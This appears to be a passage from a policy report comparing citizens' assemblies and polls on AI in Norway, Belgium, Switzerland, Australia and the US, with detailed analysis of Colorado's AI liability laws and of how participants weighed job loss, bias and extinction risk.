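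The Norwegian results can be compatible with the Belgian demand, even though people who learned more wanted AI to play a larger part in decisions. Participants rated how far they supported the authorities "opening up the use of" AI in a decision, and the question left open whether an official would still make it. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes the proposed uses mostly as help for case managers who now work by hand. For example, AI could predict how long somebody will be on sick leave, and officials could use the prediction to decide whom to invite. Someone who insists on a human in the loop could still rate this use 6 out of 7.

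Participants also remained more cautious about using AI when the stakes were higher. Support for AI in parole decisions was 0.70 points lower than in settling refugees before the event, and 0.74 points lower afterwards. The discussion raised support in every case but did not reduce the extra caution about parole. Average support for its use in parole ended about halfway between neutral and "support somewhat", which is not a strong mandate for letting software decide who is released.

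The Belgian and Swiss members became more favourable to AI during their assemblies but still wanted people in control. In a Finnish online discussion in September 2025, which was not a mini-public, participants hoped that AI would be a tool that supports people and wanted humans to make the final decisions in critical services, according to Sitra's *Summary*. The Belgian panel asked for more than this kind of human sign-off.

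Other Norwegian research suggests that officials who use AI may need to offer more human contact. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, from fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll, summarises an experiment in which 4,569 people read about either a teacher using AI to help assess students or an official using it to allocate money among schools. Using AI made both seem less warm and less competent, which made their decisions less acceptable. The effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with people directly. A human was in the loop in both cases, so human involvement alone did not reassure respondents. However, they had not deliberated, and a day of discussion might have softened their reaction.

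The demands do conflict over money. Suppose an official needs 30 minutes to decide a case by hand. If she instead reviews an AI recommendation properly in 20 minutes, the office saves a third of her time. If she glances at it for two minutes, the office saves 93%, and a human has still signed off. An office under pressure to cut costs will tend to settle for the glance, and rising public support for AI makes that easier to defend. The Belgian rule would prevent this only with a minimum time per case or some other way of checking that the review is real, and the members proposed neither.

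In the project's survey of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators, administrators were the most supportive of using AI to settle refugees, and citizens were the most sceptical about AI in public services. The officials who would decide how long a review should take therefore tend to have more confidence in AI than the people whose cases they handle, which is another reason for concern.

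## Liability for harm

Liability is the legal responsibility to answer for harm after it has happened, usually by paying the person who suffered it. It may fall on an official who approves an AI recommendation after a two-minute glance, the office that bought the software, and the company that built it. A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anybody was hurt, and the money goes to the state. An audit looks for faults, ideally before they do damage. A levy charges everyone who does a certain thing, such as cutting jobs, even if they have done nothing wrong. A company can therefore pass an audit and still owe money to a rejected job applicant, or pay a large fine while the applicant gets nothing.

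Harm from AI usually involves at least two companies. The developer can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The deployer decides how much to rely on the system's output and is normally the only one in contact with the person affected. Colorado's legislature has tried twice to divide responsibility between them.

### What Colorado's Act required of each company

Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act of May 2024, covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about people's education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Its main target was "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability.

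*SB 189* (Rice, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, sets out developers' duties. A developer had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by its system. It had to tell deployers the system's purpose, what data it was trained on, its limits, and its known or foreseeable risks. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and tell the state's attorney general if it discovered discrimination.

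A deployer owed the same reasonable care and had more paperwork. It had to keep a risk management policy, assess the impact of each system every year and tell people before using the system on them. If a decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reason, explain how much the system had contributed, and let the person correct wrong data. It also had to offer an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible.

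In return, if a company complied with the Act, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Deployers with 50 or fewer full-time employees could skip some duties under certain conditions.

However, the Act gave people who were harmed no right to sue. Only the attorney general could enforce it, so it served mainly to prevent harm and penalize violations, and compensation had to come from older laws against discrimination. A poll about the "legal responsibilities" in this Act is therefore more about what companies must do in advance than about liability in the strict sense.

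### The Stanford poll

In October 2025, before the Act took effect, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened a national sample of 202 people and a Colorado sample of 52 to discuss the Act's proposals. They first considered AI's role in the workplace, health care and housing, then consumer rights, and finally the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers.

The lab's summary of the poll gives no results for the proposals on work, health care, housing, consumer rights and legal duties, and leaves the percentages to a final report. Full results would include eight percentages per proposal, covering support before and after the event among participants and controls in both the national and Colorado samples. Without them, the summary doesn't show whether participants endorsed the duty of care, whether they wanted software firms or landlords to carry more of the burden, or whether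 the discussions changed their minds.

The Colorado sample is so small that a gap between the Colorado and national participants would have to exceed about 15 points to be meaningful.

Separate questions about each company's responsibility also fail to show how people would divide it, and a larger sample would not solve this. Suppose 80% agree that developers should be responsible for discrimination and 80% agree that deployers should be. Respondents might want an even split, might blame mostly the developer, or might not have thought about the division at all. A pollster has to ask people to divide the responsibility, for instance by asking how much of a $100 payment each company should contribute.

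Other American surveys cover prevention, but without deliberation. The Leadership Conference's *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) reports that 75% of 1,000 adults supported making companies prove that their AI decision-making systems do not discriminate. The Leadership Conference is a civil rights coalition that was campaigning for such legislation, and respondents to an ordinary poll have no reason to think about what the proof would involve. Colorado's Act required only reasonable care, a much lower standard that may also be more realistic. When two groups of tenants differ in how often they fall behind on rent, a score generally can't have the same error rates in both groups and also mean the same thing for both, so a company that proves fairness by one measure may fail another.

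### A tenant rejected on a score

*Screened Out of Housing* (2024), by the advocacy group TechEquity, found that AI-enabled tenant screening is widespread in the American rental market and that renters know little about it. For example, a landlord might buy scores from a screening firm, reject everyone below 600, and so turn down a woman who scores 540.

Under the 2024 Act, the landlord was the deployer and the screening firm was the developer. The score was clearly a substantial factor, since 60 more points would have got her the flat. The landlord had to tell her in advance that he was using the system and, after rejecting her, give her the reason and the source of the data. If the score was low because someone else with the same name had been evicted, she could have the record corrected and ask for a person to review the decision.

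A flaw in the model is harder to deal with than a wrong record. Suppose the firm's software gives lower scores to people who pay part of their rent with government housing vouchers, and most voucher holders in the area are Black. The attorney general could have acted against the firm if it had not taken reasonable care to look for such effects, and against the landlord if his annual assessment had ignored them. Neither action would necessarily have brought the woman any money. For that, she would have needed to sue under existing law.

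A suit against the developer of a scoring system can succeed. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal case in Massachusetts, tenants with housing vouchers sued the firm whose score had counted against them. SafeRent argued that it did not make the rental decisions. In 2023 a judge let the discrimination claims go ahead, and in 2024 the firm agreed to pay about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement set no precedent, so other developers can still make the same argument.

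### The companies' objections

Technology companies said the Act would force developers to leave Colorado, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). They objected to the very detailed disclosures about the risk of discrimination. Some companies and educational institutions also warned that appeals would take up most of their staff. Attorney General Phil Weiser shared part of the concern. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix the law, partly to avoid putting the state at a competitive disadvantage.

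The warning about developers leaving is the weaker of the two, because the Act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado. Critics blamed it for the software company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, but a Miami firm that sold scores to Denver landlords would have had the same duties as a Denver firm. It could avoid them only by giving up its Colorado customers, and the landlords and banks that wanted the software would then lose access to it.

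How much the warning about appeals matters depends on the size of the organisation. Suppose a university rejects 30,000 applicants a year with the help of AI. If one in five appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take 3,000 hours, the work of less than two full-time employees. If chatbots made appealing so easy that everyone did it, they would take 15,000 hours, the work of about eight employees. A university could manage that, but an online lender with 20 staff and the same number of refusals would need 40% of its staff to handle appeals.

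The lab's summary of the poll doesn't report how participants treated these objections. The closest evidence is from the Maryland surveys, where majorities supported regulation even though they found the argument about stifling innovation convincing. But that argument is an objection to regulation in general. Nobody told the respondents how many hours an appeal takes, or that a small lender might stop using the software.

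### How the legislature replaced the Act

The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to revise it in a special session in August 2025 but failed, largely because of disagreements over liability, so they postponed it to the end of June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a working group in October 2025, the month of the Stanford poll. Its members represented industry, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies, and none was there as a randomly chosen citizen. They met in private.

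The group agreed unanimously on a replacement in March 2026. Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging the 2024 Act in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law's main duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the 2024 Act never took effect.

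The table compares the two laws on the topics of the Stanford poll.

| Topic | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Replacement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employment and employment opportunities | The same, but only where an employer-employee relationship may result, which probably leaves out freelancers |
| Health care | Included, with an exemption for providers when a clinician carries out the AI's recommendation | Providers under the federal health privacy law are generally exempt |
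| Housing | Included | Leases and purchases of homes |
| Consumer rights | Notice, reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human if "technically feasible" | Notice, a description within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Legal duties | Reasonable care, risk policy, annual impact assessment, reports of discrimination | Documentation, notices and records, with liability under existing discrimination law |

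The early stages would now be lighter for the woman in Denver. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, the landlord need only post a prominent public notice that he uses a scoring system. After rejecting her, he has 30 days to explain the score's role and tell her how to find out which firm made the software and where its data came from. She can correct a false eviction record but not the score, because the right of correction excludes "opinions, predictions, scores". If the record is accurate but the model is biased, only a human review can help her.

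The law defines that review more strictly than anything the Belgian or Swiss assemblies proposed. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". On paper, this rules out the two-minute glance. But the woman gets a review only if she asks, and only as far as it is commercially reasonable. A landlord with a hundred applicants for one flat will probably argue that reviewing decisions individually is not commercially reasonable.

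### Dividing the bill

Unlike the 2024 Act, the new law also deals with liability directly. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a court that finds unlawful discrimination divides fault between developer and deployer by their relative responsibility. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract. The deployer is liable for its own acts, including uses the developer never intended.

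The special session failed over joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the whole sum from either company. Under a proportional rule, each company owes only its own share. Suppose a court awards the woman $40,000 and assigns 75% of the fault to the screening firm and 25% to the landlord. If both can pay, the firm ends up paying $30,000 and the landlord $10,000 under either rule. If the firm has gone bankrupt, she gets $10,000 under the proportional rule. Under joint and several liability, she gets the full $40,000 from the landlord, who has to try to recover $30,000 from the bankrupt firm.

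The disagreement is about who should lose out when one of the companies can't pay. Businesses think it unfair for a landlord with a quarter of the fault to pay the whole bill. The opposing argument is that the landlord chose the screening firm and could have checked its finances or insured himself, while the woman chose neither company. This seems the better argument if the landlord is a large company, but a poor one if he owns two flats.

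The division of fault also determines whether anyone repairs the model. Let F be the cost of the repair, N the number of landlords who use the software, h the damages that the flaw can be expected to cause per landlord, and s the developer's share of those damages. The developer gains from the repair if

s × N × h > F.

If a flaw costs 1,000 landlords $2,000 each and repairing it costs $500,000, the developer must bear more than 25% of the $2 million loss to have a financial reason to repair it. If landlords bear the whole loss, each would have to spend $500,000 to save $2,000, so none will pay for the repair. They could switch to another supplier, but only if they learned about the flaw.

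A powerful developer could avoid its share of liability by making customers sign contracts to cover its damages. The working group's plan did not restrict such contracts. The enacted law is tougher because it voids clauses that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination to someone else (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). This improves the incentives considerably and shows that the legislature did not simply adopt what the business side wanted.

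A screening firm may still escape liability by writing in its manual that nobody should reject a tenant on the score alone, even if it knows that busy landlords will. A landlord who does so has used the system in an unintended way. Marketing counts as well as documentation, so a sales brochure that promises "instant decisions" would undermine that defence. Courts will have to decide what happens when the brochure and the manual conflict.

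The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, objects to the new law from the opposite direction. In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, it argued that the liability rules put "pressure" on developers to alter their models' outputs, which might deceive customers and so break federal law. In the Denver case, that would mean a firm secretly raising voucher holders' scores. But a firm can also correct a model openly and tell its customers why, so the objection is stronger against secret adjustments than against liability.

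### Whether the changes went with public preferences

Someone would need to compare the Stanford poll's percentages with the enacted text to tell whether the revision followed or went against participants' wishes. The most important percentages are those for the duty of care and impact assessments, which the legislature removed, and for appeals, which it narrowed.

The surveys that give figures suggest that removing the preventive duties went against public opinion. Most of the Leadership Conference's respondents wanted proof of fairness, and most of Maryland's wanted a government test. But neither group considered what Colorado dropped, an assessment that a landlord carries out on his own software. That is a weaker protection than a government test, so people who want the test might not miss the assessment much.

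Colorado's new law keeps notice and human review, the provisions closest to what the assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland wanted. It no longer requires companies to tell people whenever they are dealing with an AI system, although nearly everyone in the Swiss survey wanted that requirement. Colorado passed a separate law on conversational AI in the same session, so chatbots still face some regulation.

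The argument continued over the rules the attorney general must write. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or a grace period. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding. He also noted that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. That criticism is fair, and an estimate would also help any future deliberative poll on the subject. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted stronger rules. The federal court has meanwhile barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado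 AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), so companies may for a while have duties that no one can enforce.

### The Belgian view of responsibility

The Belgian panel's principle was that those who develop and use AI are responsible, never the system itself. Others have taken the opposite view seriously. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In February 2024, the month the Belgian panel began, a Canadian tribunal ruled on a case in which an Air Canada chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

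The members' principle is sound on practical grounds, because making an AI system responsible would in effect cap what its makers owe. A system owns nothing, so a victim can collect from it only if somebody has first given it money or insurance, and whoever does that will want their own liability to end there.

But the principle does not divide responsibility between those who develop AI and those who use it. In the Denver case, it would hold both the screening firm and the landlord responsible, without resolving the problem the Colorado legislators faced. The members did not propose a division, and their remit did not require one.

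The members' call for prompt and deterrent sanctions for illegal deepfakes concerned punishment, not compensation. A penalty deters somebody only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what they gain, so a €10,000 fine with a 1% chance of detection deters only people who would gain less than €100. Larger fines alone would therefore achieve little if the police are as short of staff as the members thought. Speed also matters because a victim wants a fake nude taken down within hours, and a verdict two years later can't undo its circulation.

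Colorado does nearly the opposite of imposing prompt sanctions. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, and each rejected tenant might count as one. But a landlord who forgot the notices and sends them out on day 59 pays nothing, and by then the rejected tenant has probably found somewhere else to live. A cure period makes sense for honest mistakes under a new and complicated law, but it would be useless for deepfakes, because the people who make them know what they are doing.

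### When a clinician follows faulty advice

The Irish health jury wanted a regulator and a commissioner, both of which would help after something goes wrong. Neither would settle who compensates a patient if, for example, a doctor follows an AI program's advice to send her home and she turns out to have a blood clot.

Irish courts generally judge a doctor by whether a competent colleague might have done the same. If few hospitals use the program, following it against clear symptoms could well be negligent. Once most hospitals use it, following it becomes normal practice, and a patient will find it harder to prove the doctor was at fault, even though the advice was just as wrong. In public hospitals, a state scheme usually pays for negligence, so doctors seldom pay themselves.

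The patient could seek compensation from the developer instead. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so a victim of a defective program doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient still has to show that the program was defective and caused the harm, but a judge may presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. One wrong answer does not make a program defective, since even a good program misses some blood clots.

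So a patient can lose against both the doctor and the developer, because the doctor behaved normally and the program performed as well as anyone could expect. The same gap exists in medicine without AI, and some countries fill it with funds that compensate patients regardless of fault. New Zealand has had one for treatment injuries for decades. Such a fund pays victims reliably, but it gives developers less reason to repair their software unless those whose software causes more harm have to contribute more. The Colorado law would not help this patient, because it generally exempts healthcare providers and covers discrimination, not bad advice.

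## How participants weighed jobs, bias and extinction

Liability helps only people who know about the harm and can name somebody at fault. A translator who loses her customers to a chatbot has nobody to sue, because offering a cheaper service breaks no law. A patient may never learn that a diagnostic system works worse for people like her. After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim compensation. Participants who cared about these harms therefore had to ask for something else. They wrote a lot about jobs and less about bias. Neither the Belgian nor the Swiss text mentions extinction.

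Job loss here means that AI takes over enough of people's work that they lose their jobs or part of their pay. Bias means that a system works worse for some groups than for others, or treats some groups worse without good reason. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans.

Organisers rarely ask about extinction by name. They ask about AI that becomes "uncontrollable" or "dangerous", and both words cover much more than extinction. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it or switch it off. That could lead to extinction, but it could also leave everyone alive with machines running the economy, or do no more than bankrupt a bank through a faulty trading program. A dangerous system may be fully under human control, for example when criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers. Extinction doesn't strictly require a loss of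 control either, since somebody might use a system they fully control to design a lethal virus.

Even researchers who ask about extinction tend to combine it with other outcomes. Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Someone who expects machines to rule over a healthy and comfortable humanity should give a high figure, even though she expects nobody to die.

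### Jobs, taxes and basic income

In the first of its nine key messages, on work, the Belgian panel wrote that AI must help people without replacing them, and that individuals, employers and trade unions share the responsibility for adapting. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, the members understood International Monetary Fund figures to mean that AI would change the jobs of about 60% of workers and eliminate 7%. They feared that governments would raise the retirement age because AI makes work easier, that pay would fall where AI does part of a job, and that people without enough qualifications could not retrain for more specialised work. They wanted adequately funded continuous training in every profession, and mentioned a robot tax (a tax on firms that replace workers with machines) as one way to pay for it. They thought the time AI frees up should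 go into better work and more free time, not only into lower costs.

Their more radical ideas appear among the "avenues to explore" in the chapter on the economic system. They proposed taxing only the profits that come from using AI, so as not to hold back business growth. They called a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, a valid avenue in an economy where AI plays a major role. The members added that they had not reached a fully developed vision, and they proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject. When the panel voted, one member wondered whether the topic belonged in the text yet, and others felt that they knew too little about it. Some members wanted the idea of a basic income studied, but the panel did not ask for one to be introduced.

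A 25% tax on AI profits would not cover the cost of giving every adult in Belgium €1,000 a month. Belgium has roughly 9.4 million adults, so the payments would cost about €113 billion a year, nearly a fifth of the country's economic output. Replacing existing benefits would recover some of that, but raising the whole sum from the tax would require about €450 billion in AI profits a year, or roughly three quarters of Belgium's output.

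The Swiss assembly made work one of its five issues. According to the EPFL AI Center, the members wanted policymakers to impose a tax or levy on "providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI" and to rethink career transitions, for instance by adapting unemployment insurance. They also asked umbrella organisations and trade unions to set aside part of their funds for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI.

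The proposal on unemployment insurance is modest but well aimed. Swiss insurance replaces 70 or 80% of a lost salary, and most people can draw it for about a year and a half. That suits a bookkeeper looking for another bookkeeping job, but if software has taken over bookkeeping, she may need a three-year apprenticeship in something else, and the payments will stop halfway through.

The Swiss levy would probably discourage firms from replacing staff more than the Belgian tax on profits would. Suppose an insurer replaces 20 claims handlers, who cost €60,000 each a year, with software that costs €300,000 a year, saving €900,000 a year. A 10% tax on that gain leaves the insurer €810,000, so it still replaces the staff, and the state collects €90,000 a year, or €4,500 per lost job. A one-off levy of €100,000 per job would cost the insurer €2 million, more than two years of savings. Some firms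 would keep their staff instead, and the rest would pay for a lot of retraining.

The levy is much harder to administer. Somebody has to show that AI caused the job losses and that they will last, while the insurer can blame a bad year or let people go six months before it buys the software. It is also unclear who the "provider" is, and if it is the company that sells the software, it may not know how many people its customers dismissed. The tax on profits doesn't require anyone to establish who lost a job, but the authorities would have to work out how much of an insurer's profit comes from AI and how much from its premiums and investments. It also misses profits earned abroad, which the Belgian members had complained about.

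Yet the members who wrote all this were not very worried about employment. By the end of the Belgian panel, their average agreement that AI threatens employment had fallen from 2.9 to 1.5, on a scale whose lowest point is 1. With an average that low, at most a quarter of them can have been neutral or agreed. They may have expected jobs to change more often than disappear, as the IMF's figures implied, and training is useful in either case. They may also have thought the threat manageable if governments did as the panel asked.

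The Swiss survey shows more worry, though mostly about other people's jobs. Of the 734 respondents, 59% were very or extremely concerned about job losses, and half doubted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, while 14% thought it would. But only 34% thought their own job or field was likely to be replaced or deeply transformed within five years, and 39% thought it unlikely. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of online consultation in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In these consultations, 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find and 28% expected the opposite. The project concludes that fear of the economic impact rises with AI use, but it doesn't give separate figures for heavy and light users.

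Carter and colleagues list job losses and the fading of clinical skills among the Australian health jurors' concerns, but none of the jury's 15 recommendations deals with lost jobs. One does ask for health workers to receive training before they use an AI system. The organisers had asked when Australia should use AI to detect disease, and employment was a side issue.

### Bias and the Australian health jury

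The Australian jury said the most about bias, partly because the organisers raised it. According to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, the jurors' task included considering what should be done about algorithmic bias and unfair outcomes. The jurors discussed bias in small groups before they began to draft.

Their recommendations on fairness run through several parts of the text:

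- The proposed national charter must cover under-represented people, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, minorities, and people in rural and remote areas.
- Access to AI in healthcare must be a universal right of all Australians.
- Guidelines on patients' rights must be non-discriminatory and culturally appropriate.
- Training data "must strive to be adequately representative" of Australia's diversity.
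- Research behind a system should use Australian data from a representative sample, with overseas data allowed where there is a justification.

The right of access is the only recommendation the jurors put under the heading "fairness and bias". It protects people whom the health system leaves out, but equal access does little for patients whose disease a program tends to miss. Two jurors worried about extending the right beyond citizens and residents.

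The recommendation on training data drew one objection. A juror did not want mixed datasets to be compulsory, because specialised ones might serve minority groups better. Carter and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about means among people who all wanted fair outcomes, and the arithmetic supports the dissenter. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up 3.2% of Australia's population. A perfectly representative set of 10,000 scans would include about 320 of theirs, and if one person in a hundred has the disease, about three of those would show it. Nobody can tell from three cases whether a program works for a group. To measure a detection rate of around 85% to within five percentage points, researchers need about

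0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 196 cases,

which means scanning some 19,600 people from that group. A representative sample would have to include more than 600,000 Australians to reach as many. Deliberately collecting extra data from small groups is far cheaper, and the jury's wording neither requires nor forbids it.

The jury's approval standard has a similar gap. A system must perform at least as well as current care, but the jurors did not say whether it must do so for every group or only on average. Suppose doctors find 85% of cases in every group, while a program finds 90% in the majority and 70% in a minority of 3.2%. The program passes on its average of 89.4%, even though the minority gets worse care than before. A regulator could close this gap by applying the standard to each group separately, if it had enough cases from each.

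Elsewhere bias received less attention, though Carter and colleagues note that the British jury on automated decisions in 2018 and the council on biometrics in 2020 both stressed the need to avoid it. The Belgian members worried that companies train systems on foreign values, a complaint more about culture than unequal treatment, and some hoped AI would correct doctors' prejudices. The Australian jurors also noted that humans are biased, and that bias is hard to detect or even define. No Swiss proposal addresses bias. By contrast, Colorado's legislators built their first AI law around discrimination.

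Small panels may struggle to identify bias in AI on their own, because the people it harms often belong to groups with one member in the room or none. The Australian jury of 30 included one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person. That was proportionate, but if the organisers had waited for a juror to raise the subject, they would have put a lot of pressure on that person.

### What the Swiss survey and the Swiss assembly each put first

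In the Swiss exercise, survey respondents rated their concern about six problems, and these ratings can be compared directly with what an assembly wrote.

| Problem | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime, courses on scams |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for human-made work |
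| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection, rules and audits for good practice |
| AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Nothing, beyond a remark in the preamble |
| Job losses | 59% | One of the five issues, with four proposals |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Nothing specific |

The four-point gap between uncontrollable AI and job losses may be due to chance, but the question on policy priorities separates the two much more clearly. Respondents chose up to two priorities. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all answers, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1%. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40% of respondents chose uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and converting answers to respondents in the same way gives about 17% for unemployment. A 23-point gap among 734 people is too large to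 be due to chance.

The assembly's 40 members devoted one of their five issues to jobs and none to loss of control. The preamble called for limits on autonomous decisions, but the members made no proposal to set them.

The organisers drew the members only from the volunteers among the 734 respondents. The random draw alone is unlikely to explain the result. If 40% of the volunteers had this priority, a random 40 would include about 16 of them, and the chance of getting fewer than the eight needed for one working group is well under 1%. The volunteers may have cared less about uncontrolled AI than other respondents did. The organisers could check this, because every member had filled in the questionnaire before the draw.

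The wording of the survey option probably explains part of the gap. "Uncontrolled or dangerous AI" would appeal to people who fear hackers, as 81% of respondents did. The assembly addressed that fear with a task force on cybercrime. So some of the 40% got what they wanted, but it is unknown how many were thinking of AI escaping human control.

The procedure may account for the rest. A questionnaire respondent can tick "prevent uncontrolled AI" without saying how to do it, but a working group of eight had to turn its issue into concrete objectives, and then into proposals that Swiss society and politicians could carry out. This may have been easier for unemployment, because Switzerland already has an unemployment insurance scheme to adapt. By contrast, the companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly American and Chinese, and a Swiss federal office has little power over them.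 The members also set aside one cluster of issues, which the organisers' report does not name, and it may have been uncontrolled AI.

### Exercises that ranked the risks

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to have 1,000 Americans rank AI risks. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) explains the method. Participants saw two statements at a time about what would make AI safe and picked the one they preferred. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Software turned the votes into a score for each statement. A score of 67 means, roughly, that a statement wins two out of three comparisons. The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each.

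| Rank | Category | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI, including systems "taking over" | 10 |
| 7 | Structure of the industry | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic effects, including jobs | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 |
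| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 |
| 14 | Access and who feels the effects | 9 |
| 15 | Fear of too much governance | 3 |

The category averages are weak evidence that these Americans ranked a machine takeover above discrimination and unemployment, the reverse of what the Swiss members chose to write about. Jobs share their category with economic growth, inequality, democracy and the environment, so the average could hide strong concern about jobs. If three statements on jobs had scored 60 and the other 18 had scored 45, the category would average 47. The category counts also add up to 166, so some of the 136 statements were counted in more than one category.

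Participants contributed all five of the highest-scoring statements. The top one, at 67, expressed concern about over-reliance on something people don't understand. The proposal to drop regulation and let AI "run wild" came last, with 20. But the statement that AI models are dangerous and that governments should regulate them like nuclear weapons scored only 35, third from the bottom. Voters may have doubted the danger, disliked the remedy or found the comparison overblown. The moderators had also removed a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, because they judged that nobody could act on it, so the ranking could not show opposition to AI as a whole.

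Six participants later met OpenAI. One feared that AI would come to make every decision better than people do and that governments would rely on it, until "we" lose control over our lives. In this scenario, people lose control because relying on AI is convenient, without any deaths or AI revolt.

More recent rankings cover related questions. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This ranking compares AI with other issues rather than comparing the harms of AI with each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated questionnaires and see each other's answers between rounds. The 272 experts considered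 24 AI risks over the next five years, including who is most vulnerable to each and who is responsible for it. A citizens' assembly that used the same 24 risks would show where the public and the experts disagree.

A five-year horizon affects the answer. The same article cites a forecasting tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, while the forecasters with the best records put it at 0.38%. Someone who believes the 3% figure could still reasonably give almost all her attention to other things for the next five years.

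### Why extinction hardly appears

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

The remit is enough to explain what participants discussed in most exercises. Norwegians discussed refugees, sick leave and parole, the health juries discussed medicine, and Stanford's forums discussed products and a state law. In the one-day stakeholder assembly that the University of Edinburgh described, participants considered Scottish and British ambitions for AI and made proposals on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. When a group convened by the peace organisation Project Save the World spent five weeks on the risks of AI in general, it discussed human control at length. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) records the group's consensus that more attention must go to designing AI for human safety. The group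 thought a pause ideal but unrealistic. Nothing suggests that the organisers chose members by lot, and members may have joined because they were already worried.

The remit is a weaker explanation for the Belgian and Swiss results. The Belgian organisers asked which risks come with AI, and only the last of their three questions was limited to the next five years. The Swiss members chose their own issues.

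The Swiss members may not have heard the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center spoke to them about the history of AI, how it works and the resources it needs. Two members of parliament covered digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, and Olga Baranova of the association CH++ discussed the transition that AI brings. Catastrophic risk is not among the listed subjects, though somebody may have asked about it.

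The Harvard event suggests that a speaker can change listeners' estimates of AI risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed questions and counterarguments with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for another 35. According to Kestin and Soares, nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, and none lowered it. Their average rose by 12 points. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

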